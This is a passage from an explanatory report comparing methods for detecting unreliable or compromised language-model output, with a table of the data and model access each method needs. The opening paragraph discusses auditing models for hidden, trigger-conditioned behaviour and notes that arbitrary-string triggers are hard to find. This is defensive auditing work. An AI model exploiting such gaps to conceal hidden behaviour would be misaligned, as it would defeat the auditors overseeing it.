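The method gives an auditor a list of prompts to investigate, but a high rank doesn't prove that a model has hidden behaviour. Some prompts will rank highest even for a clean model, and about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%. The method is less useful for finding conditions that consist of an arbitrary string, because no related topics can reveal them. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the method's performance on larger models is unknown.

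### Data and access

The methods differ greatly in what a company needs before it can use them.

| Method | Data for fitting | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Token distances (Vazhentsev and colleagues) | Answers graded for quality | Activations in every layer, token probabilities |
| NCI and fDBD | None, or graded answers to choose $k$ | Last hidden vectors, output weights |
| D-Score | Graded texts to choose the layer and settings | Activations in one layer |
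| Combined output and hidden-state detector | Graded answers | Token scores, repeated answers, activations in one layer |
| T3 | Safe requests | None |
| Activation matching | About 10,000 ordinary prompts, a clean public model | Activations in every layer |

A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't read its activations, which rules out every method in the table except T3 and the output-based part of the combined detector. T3 also needs relatively little data, and did well on most of its benchmarks with 500 safe examples. Activation matching needs no labels, but it requires a new fine-tuning run for each suspect model.

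NCI needs no fitting, and as with the other detectors, a company can set its threshold from ordinary answers. Someone would still have to grade the answers to find out how many of the withheld ones are wrong and how many errors remain among the rest.
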